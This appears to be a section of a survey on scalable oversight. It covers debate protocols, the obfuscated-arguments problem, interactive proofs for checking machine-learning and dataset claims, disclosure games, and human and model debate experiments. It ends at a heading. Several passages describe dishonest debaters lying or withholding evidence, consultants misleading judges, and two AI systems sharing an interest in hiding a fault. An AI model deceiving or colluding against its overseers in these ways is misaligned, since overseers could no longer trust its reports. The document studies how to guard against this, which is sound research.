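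In September 2026, Holland and colleagues showed that a correct verdict does not limit what else a debate's transcript conveys to the judge.

### How little the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many binary digits of the question and the transcript a judge has to read. The computation is represented as a circuit of gates that each combine two digits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names a gate whose output he says is wrong. The judge reads the name of that gate, Alice's value for it and the two values that feed into it. This comes to log₂ s + 3 digits for a circuit with s gates, or 23 digits for a circuit with a million gates.

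No method can do much better. After reading each digit, the judge has at most two possible places to read next, depending on the digit's value, so with 19 readings she can reach at most 524,287 places. If the answer depends on every digit of a million-digit question, she needs at least 20 readings, because with 19 there would be some digits she could never reach. Letting her choose places at random saves at most about three readings.

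The paper concludes that around 20 readings are enough for a million-digit question, however complex the computation. By its formula, 20 is closer to a minimum, since a circuit with 10¹⁸ gates would need 63. The number still grows slowly, and the paper proves that a number of readings proportional to log n is enough for exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly, the problems that a debate can efficiently decide with the help of advice. These debaters again have unlimited computing power, and whether debaters with limited power could manage with so few readings is an open question.

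### A will that only the debaters have read

The guarantees require that the dispute come down to one step that the honest debater can find, that the judge can check that step, and that both debaters and the judge rely on the same source for anything the computation looks up.

The source can be wrong. In the SmartVault, if the instructions are to report whether the camera image shows a diamond, "yes" is correct even when the camera is filming a picture of one, and an honest debater will defend that answer. Human judges can also share a mistake. The probabilities in the 2023 protocol allow for disagreement among judges, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if the oracle is systematically wrong about some questions.

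Now suppose that the source is a will that Alice and Bob have read but the judge cannot read. Alice argues that the eldest daughter inherits, and Bob argues that the youngest does. Alice's transcript begins with clause 4, which she quotes as leaving everything to the eldest. Bob challenges the quotation and offers a different one. The proof depends on the judge now looking up clause 4, because she catches false entries by checking the challenged step. Without access to the will, she cannot tell which quotation is correct.

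A construction from a proof in *Debate is efficient with your time* shows why more rounds of debate do not help. Suppose the will in the envelope says either "eldest" or "youngest", and the two versions are otherwise identical. Whichever version is there, Alice says at every turn what she would honestly say if it were "eldest", and Bob says what he would honestly say if it were "youngest". One of them is honest in each case, but the two transcripts are identical, so a judge who cannot read the will must give the same verdict both times and be wrong once.

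If the two wills were equally likely at the start, the judge has one bit of uncertainty both before and after the debate. Questioning separate copies of each debater would not reduce it, because every copy of the dishonest debater can answer from the same imaginary will. A less careful liar might contradict himself and give the judge some evidence, but the proofs are meant to hold against any opponent.

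Irving and colleagues had made the same point in 2018, saying that two agents cannot usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody ever reveals the result. They also proposed that when the evidence is too large for a person to inspect, such as a picture with ten billion pixels, the debaters may reveal small parts of it, provided that they cannot misrepresent what they reveal. They tested this with images of handwritten digits and a simple classifier as the judge, which saw only a few pixels of each image. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent.

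If the judge could read any one clause of the will, the protocol would work again. She would still start out missing information, but the debate would narrow the dispute to clause 4, and reading that clause would settle it. Debate can therefore reduce how much evidence an overseer has to collect, but it cannot replace evidence she is unable to obtain.

### Obfuscated arguments

Debate can fail even when both sides have the same evidence. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano called one such failure the *obfuscated arguments problem*. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) summarises it as the debater with the wrong answer making a long, complicated argument that the other debater cannot rebut simply.

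*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* illustrates the problem using a number that is hard to factor. Suppose Alice claims that a 617-digit product of two primes is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains one. Bob has run a fast test for primes and knows that the number has factors, so one of Alice's ten claims must be false. To tell which one, he would need to know roughly how large the smaller prime is. If he guesses, he is right one time in ten, and Alice then divides the range he picked into ten more. His chance of having picked the correct range every time falls tenfold with each round.

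Alice's argument took her almost no work, but Bob would have to factor the number to refute it. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either. (A judge who knew about the fast test could run it herself here, but many questions have no such shortcut.) Everyone has the evidence, but settling the question now takes too much computation for the honest debater as well as the judge.

Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by making Alice write out the whole argument in advance. To show by division that a 617-digit number is prime, she would have to list at least 10³⁰⁸ divisions, so she could never finish the argument for her false claim. The same requirement also rules out true claims that have no complete argument of manageable length. The 2025 proposal compares this requirement to documenting how and why every part of a large piece of software works, in enough detail to answer any plausible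 criticism beforehand.

### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

*Prover-estimator debate* no longer requires Bob to say where the flaw is. Alice, the prover, divides a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only says how probable each one is, and Alice has to show that he is mistaken. Simplified a little, the protocol is as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes.
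2. Alice divides the claim into a few subclaims. She also says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right.
3. Bob assigns a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities picks one combination. If it shows that his earlier probability was off in the direction Alice named, she gains in proportion to the difference. If it was off in the other direction, she loses.
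5. Alice picks a subclaim, and the debate returns to the second step.
6. In the last round, a human judgment takes the place of the random draw.

Bob is sure that the 617-digit number in the example is not prime, but he doesn't know which range contains the smaller factor, so he gives each range a probability of 10 per cent. His probabilities are consistent because every combination he considers possible has a factor in one of the ranges. The draw therefore agrees with his original estimate, and Alice gains nothing by calling that estimate too low.

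She now has to pick a range where Bob is mistaken. Since she doesn't know where the factor is either, she will probably pick a range without one, and Bob's 10 per cent is then only ten percentage points too high. As she keeps dividing that range, he gives each part 1 per cent, then 0.1 per cent, and so on. By the time the debate reaches a single number that a person can check, his probability is almost exactly right and Alice has almost nothing to gain.

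In harder cases, Bob may not know what probabilities to give. The paper proves that he can find suitable ones by testing estimates against Alice's strategy and correcting them until she cannot, on average, distinguish the true answers from answers drawn using his probabilities. His work grows only polynomially with the length of the question, but it includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in each round. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so q has to stay small.

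### Arguments that survive small errors

An honest Alice may lose even though she is right, because Bob can cast a little doubt on each of her subclaims. The theorem protects her if her argument is *stable*. An argument has stability ρ if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε.

Suppose that 400 of 600 studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most of them do. An opponent would have to overturn about 100 of the 400 to reverse the majority. If the opponent picked those at random, each of the 400 would have a 1 in 4 chance of being overturned, and the conclusion would certainly change, so ρ is 4. Now suppose that a conclusion depends on all of 100 subclaims being true. One error in a random place has a 1 in 100 chance of falling on any given subclaim, but it always changes the conclusion, so ρ is 100.

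An earlier preprint defined stability differently, which left an error in the main theorem. A July 2026 revision corrected the error.

Stability affects how much an honest Alice can expect to gain. If the debate divides the claim d times, the theorem guarantees her an average gain of at least 1 / ρᵈ⁺¹. Suppose the claim is that a transcript of a million steps contains no error, and each round divides it in half. Both halves have to be correct, so ρ is 2, and 20 rounds reduce a million steps to one. Her guaranteed gain is then about one two-millionth. Bob has to keep his errors smaller than that to distinguish a dishonest Alice from an honest one. His work grows with the inverse square of the error he can allow, which here is a factor of about four trillion. Writing out the million steps, as in doubly-efficient debate, would take much less work.

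Prover-estimator debate is therefore better suited to conclusions that rest on many pieces of evidence, none of them essential, than to mathematical proofs, where one wrong sign can ruin the result. The paper compares a good argument to software with many reliable tests. Bob may doubt any one test, but together they can still show that the code probably works.

The protocol rejects a true claim if an honest Alice can find only unstable arguments for it, because it cannot distinguish true claims from false ones when the arguments are unstable. An overseer who used the protocol would therefore have to accept losing some correct answers. The protocol still does not reward Alice for false claims, because the limit on what a dishonest Alice can gain on average does not require stability. The paper says the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe.

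The final human judgment matters as much here as in the earlier protocols. Alice's last and most valuable chance to expose a dishonest Bob comes when his probability is compared with the judge's answer about one small piece of evidence. If the debaters had read the will but the judge had not, the judge could not give that answer, and Bob could insist to the end that clause 4 names the youngest daughter.

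## Checking claims about data the overseer has not seen

The judge in the debate over the will could not look up any of its clauses, but most overseers can collect some evidence themselves. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model, for example, cannot gather the million patient records that the seller used, but it can test the model on a few hundred of its own patients. If someone with more data helps interpret that small sample, the hospital can learn much more from it than it could alone, even if the helper might be lying.

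### Proofs about a learned rule

Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, asked whether checking a machine-learning result can take less data than producing it. In their setting, a prover has studied many labelled examples and proposes a rule for predicting the labels of new ones. The verifier can draw examples from the same source but wants to draw far fewer. A rule's *loss* is the share of cases it gets wrong. The verifier has a class of rules in mind, such as all decision trees of a certain size, and wants to be sure that

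loss of the proposed rule ≤ lowest loss of any rule in the class + ε.

The class is *PAC verifiable* if the two parties have a procedure that meets two conditions whatever the source of the data. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a learning standard Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984.) If the prover is honest, the verifier must, with probability at least 1 − δ, end up with a rule that satisfies the inequality. If the prover is dishonest, even with unlimited computing power, the probability that the verifier accepts a rule that violates the inequality must be at most δ. The verifier and the honest prover must both be efficient.

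The left side of the inequality is easy to check by trying the rule on fresh examples. The overseer of the loan system needed only 29, because she knew that some rule in the class was perfect. Without that knowledge, she also has to find out how well the best rule does, because a rule that is wrong 15 per cent of the time might be the best in its class or one of the worst.

For some classes, the prover can supply evidence on this point. Suppose a lender scores applicants from 0 to 100 and wants a cut-off above which to predict repayment. The prover proposes 50, which is wrong for 25 per cent of applicants. It also reports that 12 per cent of applicants score below 40 and repay, while 12 per cent score 60 or more and default. Any cut-off below 40 is wrong about everyone in the second group, and any other cut-off is wrong about everyone in the first, so every cut-off is wrong for at least 12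 per cent of applicants. The proposed cut-off is therefore wrong at most about twice as often as the best one. The verifier only has to check the three percentages, and about 6,000 random applicants are enough to estimate them all to within two points with 95 per cent confidence.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such evidence always exists for half of the lowest loss, so their guarantee for this class allows a loss up to about twice the lowest. Verifying a single cut-off takes about as many examples as finding a good one. But if the lender has d branches and each needs its own cut-off, learning the cut-offs takes a number of examples proportional to d, while verifying them takes only about √d. For 10,000 branches, that is 100 examples instead of 10,000, before adjusting for accuracy and smaller factors.

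The verifier has too few examples to estimate each branch separately, so it tests whether its sample looks like one drawn from the distribution that the prover describes. If the misclassified applicants are spread evenly over the 10,000 branches, as the prover claims, a sample of 500 should include about 12 pairs from the same branch. If they come from only a quarter of the branches, it should include about 50. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) shows that PAC verification in general is closely related to this kind of test.

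In another protocol, the prover can choose any case and find out its label, as a laboratory can choose which compound to test, while the verifier sees only random cases. The protocol applies to a broad class of rules that includes decision trees.

1. The verifier runs a standard learning algorithm that needs the labels of specially chosen cases, and asks the prover for them.
2. It constructs the list so that some of the cases, in places the prover cannot identify, are ones whose labels it already knows.
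3. If the prover gets any of these wrong, the verifier rejects.
4. Otherwise, the verifier uses the answers to find out which patterns in the data matter, and estimates the weight of each from its own random examples.

A prover that lies about 5 per cent of the list has roughly a 5 per cent chance of passing 60 hidden checks, and the algorithm can tolerate a few undetected lies. Researchers believe that no fast method can learn this class from random examples alone. But a moderate number of random examples is enough to determine the rule, so the prover mainly reduces the amount of computation the verifier has to do.

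A prover can also be of little help. Goldwasser and colleagues construct a class of randomly chosen rules, each of which predicts "no" for exactly half of all possible cases. If the true label is always "yes", the best rule is the one whose "no" cases come up least often. The verifier therefore has to learn how often different cases come up. However much data the prover has, this takes as many examples as learning a good rule would, up to a logarithmic factor.

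Mutreja and Shafer (2022) proved in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* that a verifier needs on the order of √d/ε² examples. Learning takes on the order of d/ε². Here d is the class's *VC dimension*, the largest number of cases that its rules can label in every possible way. Ignoring constant factors, with d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, verifying needs 10,000 examples and learning needs a million.

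### Proofs about a whole dataset

A buyer may want to know about the data themselves, such as how varied they are. Let N be the number of values that a record could take. Without help, a buyer needs on the order of N/log N samples to estimate how many of the values occur, the entropy of the distribution, or its distance from uniform. Herman and Rothblum (2022), in *Verifying The Unseen*, showed that a verifier can check a prover's claims about these quantities with about √N samples and one message each way. For a million possible values, that is about 1,000 samples instead of about 70,000, again ignoring constants. Their method works for every property that renaming the values does not change.

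In that protocol, the honest prover knows the whole distribution and may need a lot of computation. *Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proofs for Distribution Properties*, their 2023 paper, needs only a prover that runs in polynomial time. Herman (2024), in *Public Coin Interactive Proofs for Label-Invariant Distribution Properties*, gave a version in which the verifier sends only random bits. It needs about N^(2/3) samples, or 10,000 in the example, because the verifier cannot ask questions that depend on its own sample. Du, Tankala and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties*, studied verifiers that must keep their samples private from the prover. They proved that if the privacy requirement is strict enough, secret coin tosses give the verifier no advantage in a protocol with one message each way.

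Alessandro Chiesa and Tom Gur, who introduced these proofs in 2018, showed why the verifier needs so many samples. Suppose the prover claims that all N values are equally common. The verifier knows exactly what such data look like, so it can generate the honest prover's messages itself. It can therefore run any protocol for checking this claim without a prover, and testing the claim without a prover takes on the order of √N samples.

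Canonne, Polgar and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Statistical Properties*, point out that this argument still holds when there are several provers with the same data. But they found that checking the opposite claim, that the values are far from equally common, takes only a fixed number of samples however large N is. In each round of their basic protocol, the verifier tosses a coin. On heads it takes a record from the data, and on tails it makes one up by choosing one of the N values at random. It sends the record to the prover, who has to say whether it came from the data or was made up.

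If only half of the N values occur in the data, all equally often, the prover can answer correctly 75 per cent of the time by saying "data" whenever it sees one of them. If all N values are equally common, no prover can do better than 50 per cent. A verifier that runs 100 rounds and requires at least 63 correct answers will be wrong less than 1 per cent of the time in either case. Canonne and colleagues argue that the claim that data are not uniform is also the more useful one to check, since few buyers want data that look like uniform noise.

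All these protocols require the verifier to have samples that the prover did not choose, because a dishonest prover could otherwise take them from invented data. Canonne and colleagues suggest that a seller could commit to the dataset in advance and let each buyer open a few records at random. This would show that the records belong to the committed dataset, but a hospital would still need another reason to believe that they describe real patients.

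Du and colleagues leave verification without any samples as an open goal. One of their ideas is to give the verifier samples in only some rounds and make all rounds look the same, so that a prover who wants to pass has to answer every round as if the verifier had samples. Better access to the data also reduces the number of samples needed. They mention recent work in which a verifier that can, for example, restrict its sampling to chosen values needs a number of samples that is only a power of log N.

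### Two provers and one experiment

A second informed party can reduce the verifier's work further. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) considers a researcher who must choose the more accurate of two models when checking even one prediction takes an expensive experiment. For example, the models might predict how proteins interact, and checking a prediction might require purifying and imaging the proteins. Two provers offer to help, and at least one of them is honest.

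In the simplest protocol, the researcher picks cases at random and sends them to both provers. Each prover reports what the models predict and what the experiments show. If the reports agree, they must be correct, because one prover is honest. If they disagree, the researcher checks one disputed item and uses all the reports from the prover who was right about it. The protocol takes at most one experiment, however many cases there are.

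A more elaborate protocol finds a model whose loss is at most a small percentage above the better model's, even when both losses are tiny. With a single prover, the researcher would have to run experiments on almost every possible case to be equally sure.

The researcher must be able to choose which item to check. Canetti and colleagues prove that if she can get only random cases with their correct labels, she needs at least 1/η of them to be sure the model she chooses is within η of the better one. For a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points, she needs at least 1,000 experiments instead of one. The same minimum applies if she doesn't know how common the cases are.

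### Rivals who can prove what they say

Canetti and colleagues assume that one prover is honest. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when self-interest is enough to bring out the truth. Their result for rival parties relies on four premises:

1. The parties know the relevant facts and can prove them.
2. They may stay silent or be vague, but they cannot pass off a falsehood as true.
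3. A decision-maker who has all the evidence makes the right decision.
4. Whenever the decision would be wrong, at least one party would prefer the right one.

Suppose two daughters each have a copy of their mother's will that a judge can authenticate. The will names the older daughter, but the judge is about to award the estate to the younger. The older daughter prefers the right decision and can secure it by producing the will, so she does. The same reasoning rules out every other wrong decision. The judge doesn't have to know what each daughter wants or interpret her silence.

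Milgrom and Roberts also found that a sophisticated decision-maker may not need rivals. Suppose a seller has a certificate that grades a product from 1 to 5, and the buyer knows this. A seller with a 5 will show it. The buyer will therefore take silence to mean a grade of 4 or lower, so a seller with a 4 will show it too, and so on until only a seller with a 1 has nothing to gain by showing the certificate. This works because the buyer knows what kind of evidence the seller has and what the seller wants, but an overseer may not know these things about an AI system.

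Competition fails to reveal information if the rivals share an interest in hiding it. Suppose the will leaves everything to a hospital, but the daughters would share the estate if nobody found the will. Neither daughter then has a reason to produce it. Similarly, two AI systems may both score higher if a fault stays hidden. A daughter's silence is also hard to interpret if she may never have seen the will.

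If the daughters can forge wills that the judge cannot tell from real ones, producing a will proves nothing. The judge may see two wills, one naming each daughter, and be as unable to decide between them as when the debaters quoted clause 4 differently. The oracle that debaters share with the judge prevents this problem, and authentication plays the same role for the wills.

### A warning without proof

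Even a party that has nothing to gain by lying may be unable to communicate a warning. In the oversight game Tong describes, a robot and its human operator want the same outcome, but only the robot knows whether its proposed action is safe, and only the operator knows how much she values speed compared with safety.

A warehouse robot proposes a fast grab at an item on a high shelf. Its sensors have detected a partly collapsed bracket, so the grab will probably bring down the stack. The operator can't read the sensors and puts the chance of a hazard at 30 per cent. She values the grab at 430 points on average if it is safe and −840 if it isn't, so her expected value is

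0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49 points.

She is therefore willing to let it go ahead, and would stop it only if she thought the chance of a hazard was above 34 per cent. The robot can ask her to review the action, with a penalty of 100 points. But if she does not treat the request as evidence of danger, she will approve the grab anyway. Asking would then only lose 100 points, so the robot doesn't ask and the stack falls.

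Now suppose both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. The request then tells the operator what she needs to know, and she stops the grab. The robot isn't sure that she cares enough about safety to do this, and gives it a probability of one half. The average gain from this understanding, over safe and hazardous proposals, is

0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 points,

which is the cost of non-credible communication in this example.

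Tong shows two ways repeated rounds can help. First, the operator can learn from accidents. A hazardous grab causes a visible accident 90 per cent of the time and a safe one never does, so she will probably discover the hazard after the first hazardous grab, but only by letting it happen. Second, the robot can ask only about hazards, and keep to this rule even if she ignores its first request. If she knows the rule, she can take that request into account from the next round onward.

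The model gives little reassurance about an AI system with aims of its own. The robot's request is credible because the robot shares the operator's aims and she knows under what conditions it asks. A robot that gained from the dangerous grab would not ask. A trustworthy photograph of the bracket would inform her even if they had not agreed on what a request means.

### Complete disclosure that the buyer cannot use

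Milgrom and Roberts also assume that a decision-maker who has all the evidence can draw the right conclusion from it. Sanjeev Arora, Boaz Barak and colleagues (2010), in *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, showed how a seller could exploit a buyer who cannot do this. In their example, a bank sells *derivatives*, products whose payouts depend on other assets such as loans. The bank knows that some of its loans are "lemons", which are certain to default. It combines its loans into derivatives that each pay a fixed sum unless too many of their loans default. The contracts list every loan in every derivative.

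Suppose the bank has 10 million loans. 80,000 are lemons, and each of the others has a 50 per cent chance of defaulting. The bank creates 10,000 products with 10,000 loans each, so the average loan is in ten products. A product pays unless more than 5,200 of its loans default. If the bank assigns the loans at random, each product contains about 80 lemons, and on average about 5,040 of its loans default. A product then fails about once in 1,500 times, so the lemons hardly matter to the buyer.

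But the bank can secretly pick 80 products and put 600 lemons in each. Each of these products then has about 5,300 expected defaults and a 98 per cent chance of failing. The bank keeps whatever the loans earn beyond what the products pay out, so it saves money each time a product fails.

The buyer doesn't know which loans are lemons, but she can look for products that have unusually many loans in common. Two ordinary products share 10 loans on average and two doctored ones share 13, but there are about 50 million pairs of products, and about ten million ordinary pairs share 13 or more loans by chance. The lists contain enough information to identify the doctored products, because 80 honestly assembled products would almost never share as many loans in total as the doctored ones do, but there are about 10²⁰¹ groups of 80 to compare.

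This is a version of the planted dense subgraph problem, a relative of the hidden clique problem. Arora and colleagues assume that no polynomial-time method can detect the pattern when it is faint enough. Nobody has proved this, just as nobody has proved that factoring is hard. If the assumption is true, the buyer lacks the computation needed to tell which products the bank has doctored.

Arora and colleagues show that when a buyer's computation is limited, pooled products can increase the harm that comes from the seller knowing more than the buyer. Economists usually expect pooling to reduce this harm. A buyer who knows that the trick is possible but can't detect it will pay less for every product, including those from honest banks. The result shows that a bank could use the trick, but it is not evidence that any bank has.

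### When a remedy for one gap helps with the other

Disclosing more about the products' contents would not help this buyer find the pattern, because she already has the complete lists. A developer who has a model's weights but cannot interpret them is in a similar position. A rival could help the buyer if the rival has found the doctored products, gains by exposing them, and can easily prove the claim. The proof is easy because a list of the 80 products serves as a witness. The buyer can count the loans shared by each of the 3,160 pairs and see that the total is far too high.

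The products are hard to find, and a rival bank would have to do the same search as the buyer. The bank that planted the pattern has no reason to reveal it, though a former employee might. Competition therefore closes a computational gap only if someone who wants to reveal the result has already done the computation or is able to do it.

An honest bank has no known witness of this kind to show that its products are free of hidden patterns, but it could let a public lottery assign the loans. The buyer would then only have to check that the bank followed the lottery.

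Methods for proving that a computation is correct can also help a verifier that lacks data, if it can obtain a trusted sample. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) gives a general protocol in which the verifier draws enough examples that every rule in a given class has a loss on the sample close to its true loss. The prover proposes a rule and proves that it is close to the best in the class for that sample. The proof saves the verifier from searching the class, but the verifier still needs about as many examples as it would to learn a rule itself.

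A limit on the prover's computation can also help the verifier. Herman and Rothblum's *How to Verify Any (Reasonable) Distribution Property* (2024) extends their proofs to a much wider range of properties, with a prover that, like the verifier, can only draw samples. The protocol is secure if nobody can quickly find two texts with the same hash, so a prover with unlimited computing power might be able to cheat. The verifier must still draw its own samples to check whether the prover's description of the data is true, because the hash only prevents the prover from changing that description later.

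## Debate experiments that withhold a text and those that withhold skill

The theory of debate concerns a judge who has all the evidence but too little computing power. In 2018, however, most AI systems were weaker than the people who would judge them, so in the first experiment Irving and colleagues let the debaters see something the judge could not. They acknowledged that this replaced "thinks better" with "knows more". For several years, most debate experiments with language models also withheld information from the judge. Their results apply directly to informational gaps, but researchers disagree about what they show for computational ones.

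### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

In each game, two debaters see an image of a handwritten digit and the judge does not. One debater names the right digit and the other a wrong one. They take turns showing the judge one pixel of the pen stroke, until four or six are visible. The judge is a small neural network that Irving and colleagues trained to recognise digits from randomly chosen pixels, and it picks whichever of the two digits better fits the pixels shown. The debaters cannot misreport a pixel, but they can choose pixels that suit their claims. A search program chooses each move after simulating 10,000 continuations against the judge, so both sides play close to their best.

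| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | After debate, liar names no digit | After debate, liar names a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

In the third column, the liar wins if the judge picks any wrong digit. In the last column, the liar must commit to one wrong digit in advance, though the honest debater wins an image only if it beats all nine possible lies. Making the liar commit in advance helped the judge more than showing the judge two extra pixels.

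The lies that succeeded were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Every pixel in the stroke of a 5 may also fit an 8. To refute the 8, the honest debater would have had to show a blank spot where an 8 would have ink, which the rules did not allow. The kind of evidence debaters are allowed to show therefore limits which lies they can expose.

Simple programs recognise complete digits almost every time, so this judge was limited by missing pixels rather than by a lack of skill. The experiment showed that competing debaters select more useful evidence than random selection would. It did not test whether a judge can follow reasoning that she could not have produced.

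Irving and colleagues also tried a game in which people argued in words about whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and each debater could reveal one pixel. Alice might say that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye, and Bob that it contains a blade of grass. Alice would then point out that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. If Alice lied about a pixel's colour, Bob could reveal that pixel, so if he didn't, he was in effect agreeing with her. The researchers found it extremely hard to lie to players who knew the game, but they played it only informally.

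### Stories the judge cannot read

In early trials, debates of one or two turns between people about a written passage did not significantly improve judges' accuracy, according to *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024). The first clear success came from longer debates in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), which used difficult questions about science fiction stories averaging 27,700 characters. Only the debaters could read the story. Each question had a right answer and a plausible wrong one, and before 91 per cent of the debates the judge gave each answer a 45 to 55 per cent chance of being right.

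The participants were nineteen people at New York University, twelve of them from its debate team. On each turn a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story, and the software highlighted exact quotations so the judge knew they were genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop.

Michael and colleagues compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time. The consultant could write and quote twice as much per turn as each debater. They meant consultancy to represent a worst case of training an AI system on human approval when people cannot tell its true answers from its false ones.

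Judges were right in 84 per cent of 154 debates and 74 per cent of 96 consultancies. Debates were also shorter, and revealed only 3.5 per cent of the story on average. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, debate had no advantage. GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already used, and it was bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87 per cent of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74 per cent when it argued for the right one. Dishonest human consultants fooled judges 40 per cent of the time.

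These accuracies look better than the judges' scores, which took points off for extra rounds and for confidence in a wrong answer. A judge who reported even odds at the start, without reading any further, would have scored −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates and between −1.16 and −1.24 in the other three conditions, so they beat that baseline only in human debates.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues got better results from AI debaters. They had GPT-4-Turbo, a leading model of the time, write sixteen versions of each argument, and a model that could not see the story picked the most persuasive. Debates lasted three rounds. The judges were language models and 21 trained people, who made 953 judgments on 47 questions in the main test. The table compares the two studies.

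| Judges and debaters | No help | Consultancy | Debate | With the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People judging people (Michael and colleagues) | About 50% | 74% | 84% | About 92.5% (estimate) |
| People judging GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | About 50% | 80% | 78% | About 92.5% (estimate) |
| People judging GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% | At least 89% (estimate) |
| Models judging GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

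Khan and colleagues also compared debaters of different strengths. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, because persuasiveness helped the debater arguing for the right answer more than it helped the opponent. In consultancy, greater persuasiveness made the judge less accurate. These results matter for training because a developer can reward persuasiveness without knowing the right answers.

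### Quotations the judge can trust

Both studies gave the judge a little evidence that nobody could fake. Khan and colleagues' software searched the story for each quotation, ignoring capitals and punctuation, and marked the quotation as verified or unverified. Their model judges were less accurate with only the debaters' arguments than with both arguments and quotations. They were most accurate with only the quotations, so the arguments helped the dishonest debater more than the honest one.

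Without trusted quotations, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge could not tell which debater to believe, like the judge who heard two versions of clause 4. Verified quotations serve the same purpose as the shared oracle in the theory. Most human judges in Khan and colleagues' survey said they relied mainly on quotations.

An exact quotation can still mislead if the speaker leaves out the sentence that contradicts it. Khan and colleagues' human judges had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant in 74 per cent of the consultancies they got wrong. In Michael and colleagues' study, the figure was 52 per cent of about 25 errors. A judge who sees no contrary evidence can't tell whether the story contains none or the consultant is hiding it. In a debate, the opponent can read the story too and has a reason to quote the missing sentence,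 much as rivals with verifiable documents have a reason to produce them.

The honest debater still has to find the right sentence to quote. In the debates that Khan and colleagues' judges got wrong, the most common fault was that the honest debater chose poor quotations, which happened in 67 per cent of them. In 26 per cent, the right answer was hard to show by quoting, and in 14 per cent it depended on large inferences beyond the text. These last cases come closest to a computational gap, because the judge could have had every relevant sentence and still not seen what followed from them.

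### Tasks with no hidden text

Khan and colleagues tried debate without a hidden text before they settled on stories. When GPT-4 was both debater and judge on ten sets of test questions, debate did worse than the best single-model method on nine of them. They then had GPT-4 debate with a weaker model, Claude 2, as the judge. On tasks such as MMLU, a test of college-level knowledge, Claude 2 did no better after the debates than when it answered directly. The researchers suspected that Claude 2 could not weigh the arguments well enough.

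Kenton and colleagues made the comparison on a larger scale, with 128 questions from each of nine tasks. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued, and four models of equal or lower ability judged. Three tasks had an article that only the debaters or consultant could read, and software verified their quotations. Five had no article and tested mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge. The ninth used images that the judge could also see. GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, was used both with and without a hidden article that explained the answer.

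| Kind of task | Debate compared with consultancy | Debate compared with the judge answering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden article | More accurate | More accurate than a judge without the article, but no better than one who had it |
| No hidden article | More accurate | Little or no advantage for a judge somewhat weaker than the debaters |

Debate beat consultancy on every task, but Kenton and colleagues call consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. A misleading consultant can make the judge less accurate than she would be alone. Comparing debate with a judge who answers alone shows whether debate helps, and in that comparison it had a clear advantage only on tasks where the judge could not see the article.

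Ordinary consultancy also differs from debate in two ways, since the judge hears only one side and nobody rebuts it. In *double consultancy*, the judge gets a case for each answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes this as the strongest baseline in the study that introduced it. If debate beats double consultancy, that shows rebuttal adds something beyond hearing both sides.

Kenton and colleagues got more encouraging results when they let the models choose which answer to defend. A lone consultant convinced the judge equally often whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. When an opponent argued for the other answer, the judge was much better at rejecting a wrong choice, though slightly worse at accepting a right one. So even where debate does little to improve the judge's accuracy, it may make training less likely to reinforce a model's mistakes.

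### Can a hidden text stand in for expertise?

Khan and colleagues gave practical reasons for hiding a text. Hiding it forces the judge to use the debate, which she might ignore if she could answer the question herself. Researchers can also use the best available model as the judge, because the debaters still have the advantage of seeing the text. And a long story contains sentences that seem to support the wrong answer. On knowledge and mathematics questions, by contrast, models that had to defend a wrong answer often conceded, which made the judge look accurate without testing her.

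Michael and colleagues add that the stories were far too long to fit into the debate, as the scientific literature would be in a debate about medicine. Their judges had to decide how much evidence to ask for, and they lost points for each extra round. This is a fair model of an overseer who can get more evidence but must give something up to get it.

Kenton and colleagues object that the restriction is artificial. Future AI systems will probably surpass people in mathematics, logic and creativity as well as in what they have read, and a hidden story represents only the last of these. Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues acknowledge the same limit. The objection is stronger than it first appears, because the main practical advantage of a hidden text, that the judge starts without an opinion, also removes part of the problem. An overseer who lacks skill usually has an opinion from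 her own weaker reasoning and has to decide when to abandon it.

A hidden text is a reasonable stand-in for a specialist's extra facts but a poor one for their ability to draw conclusions from facts that everyone has.

### Judges with opinions of their own

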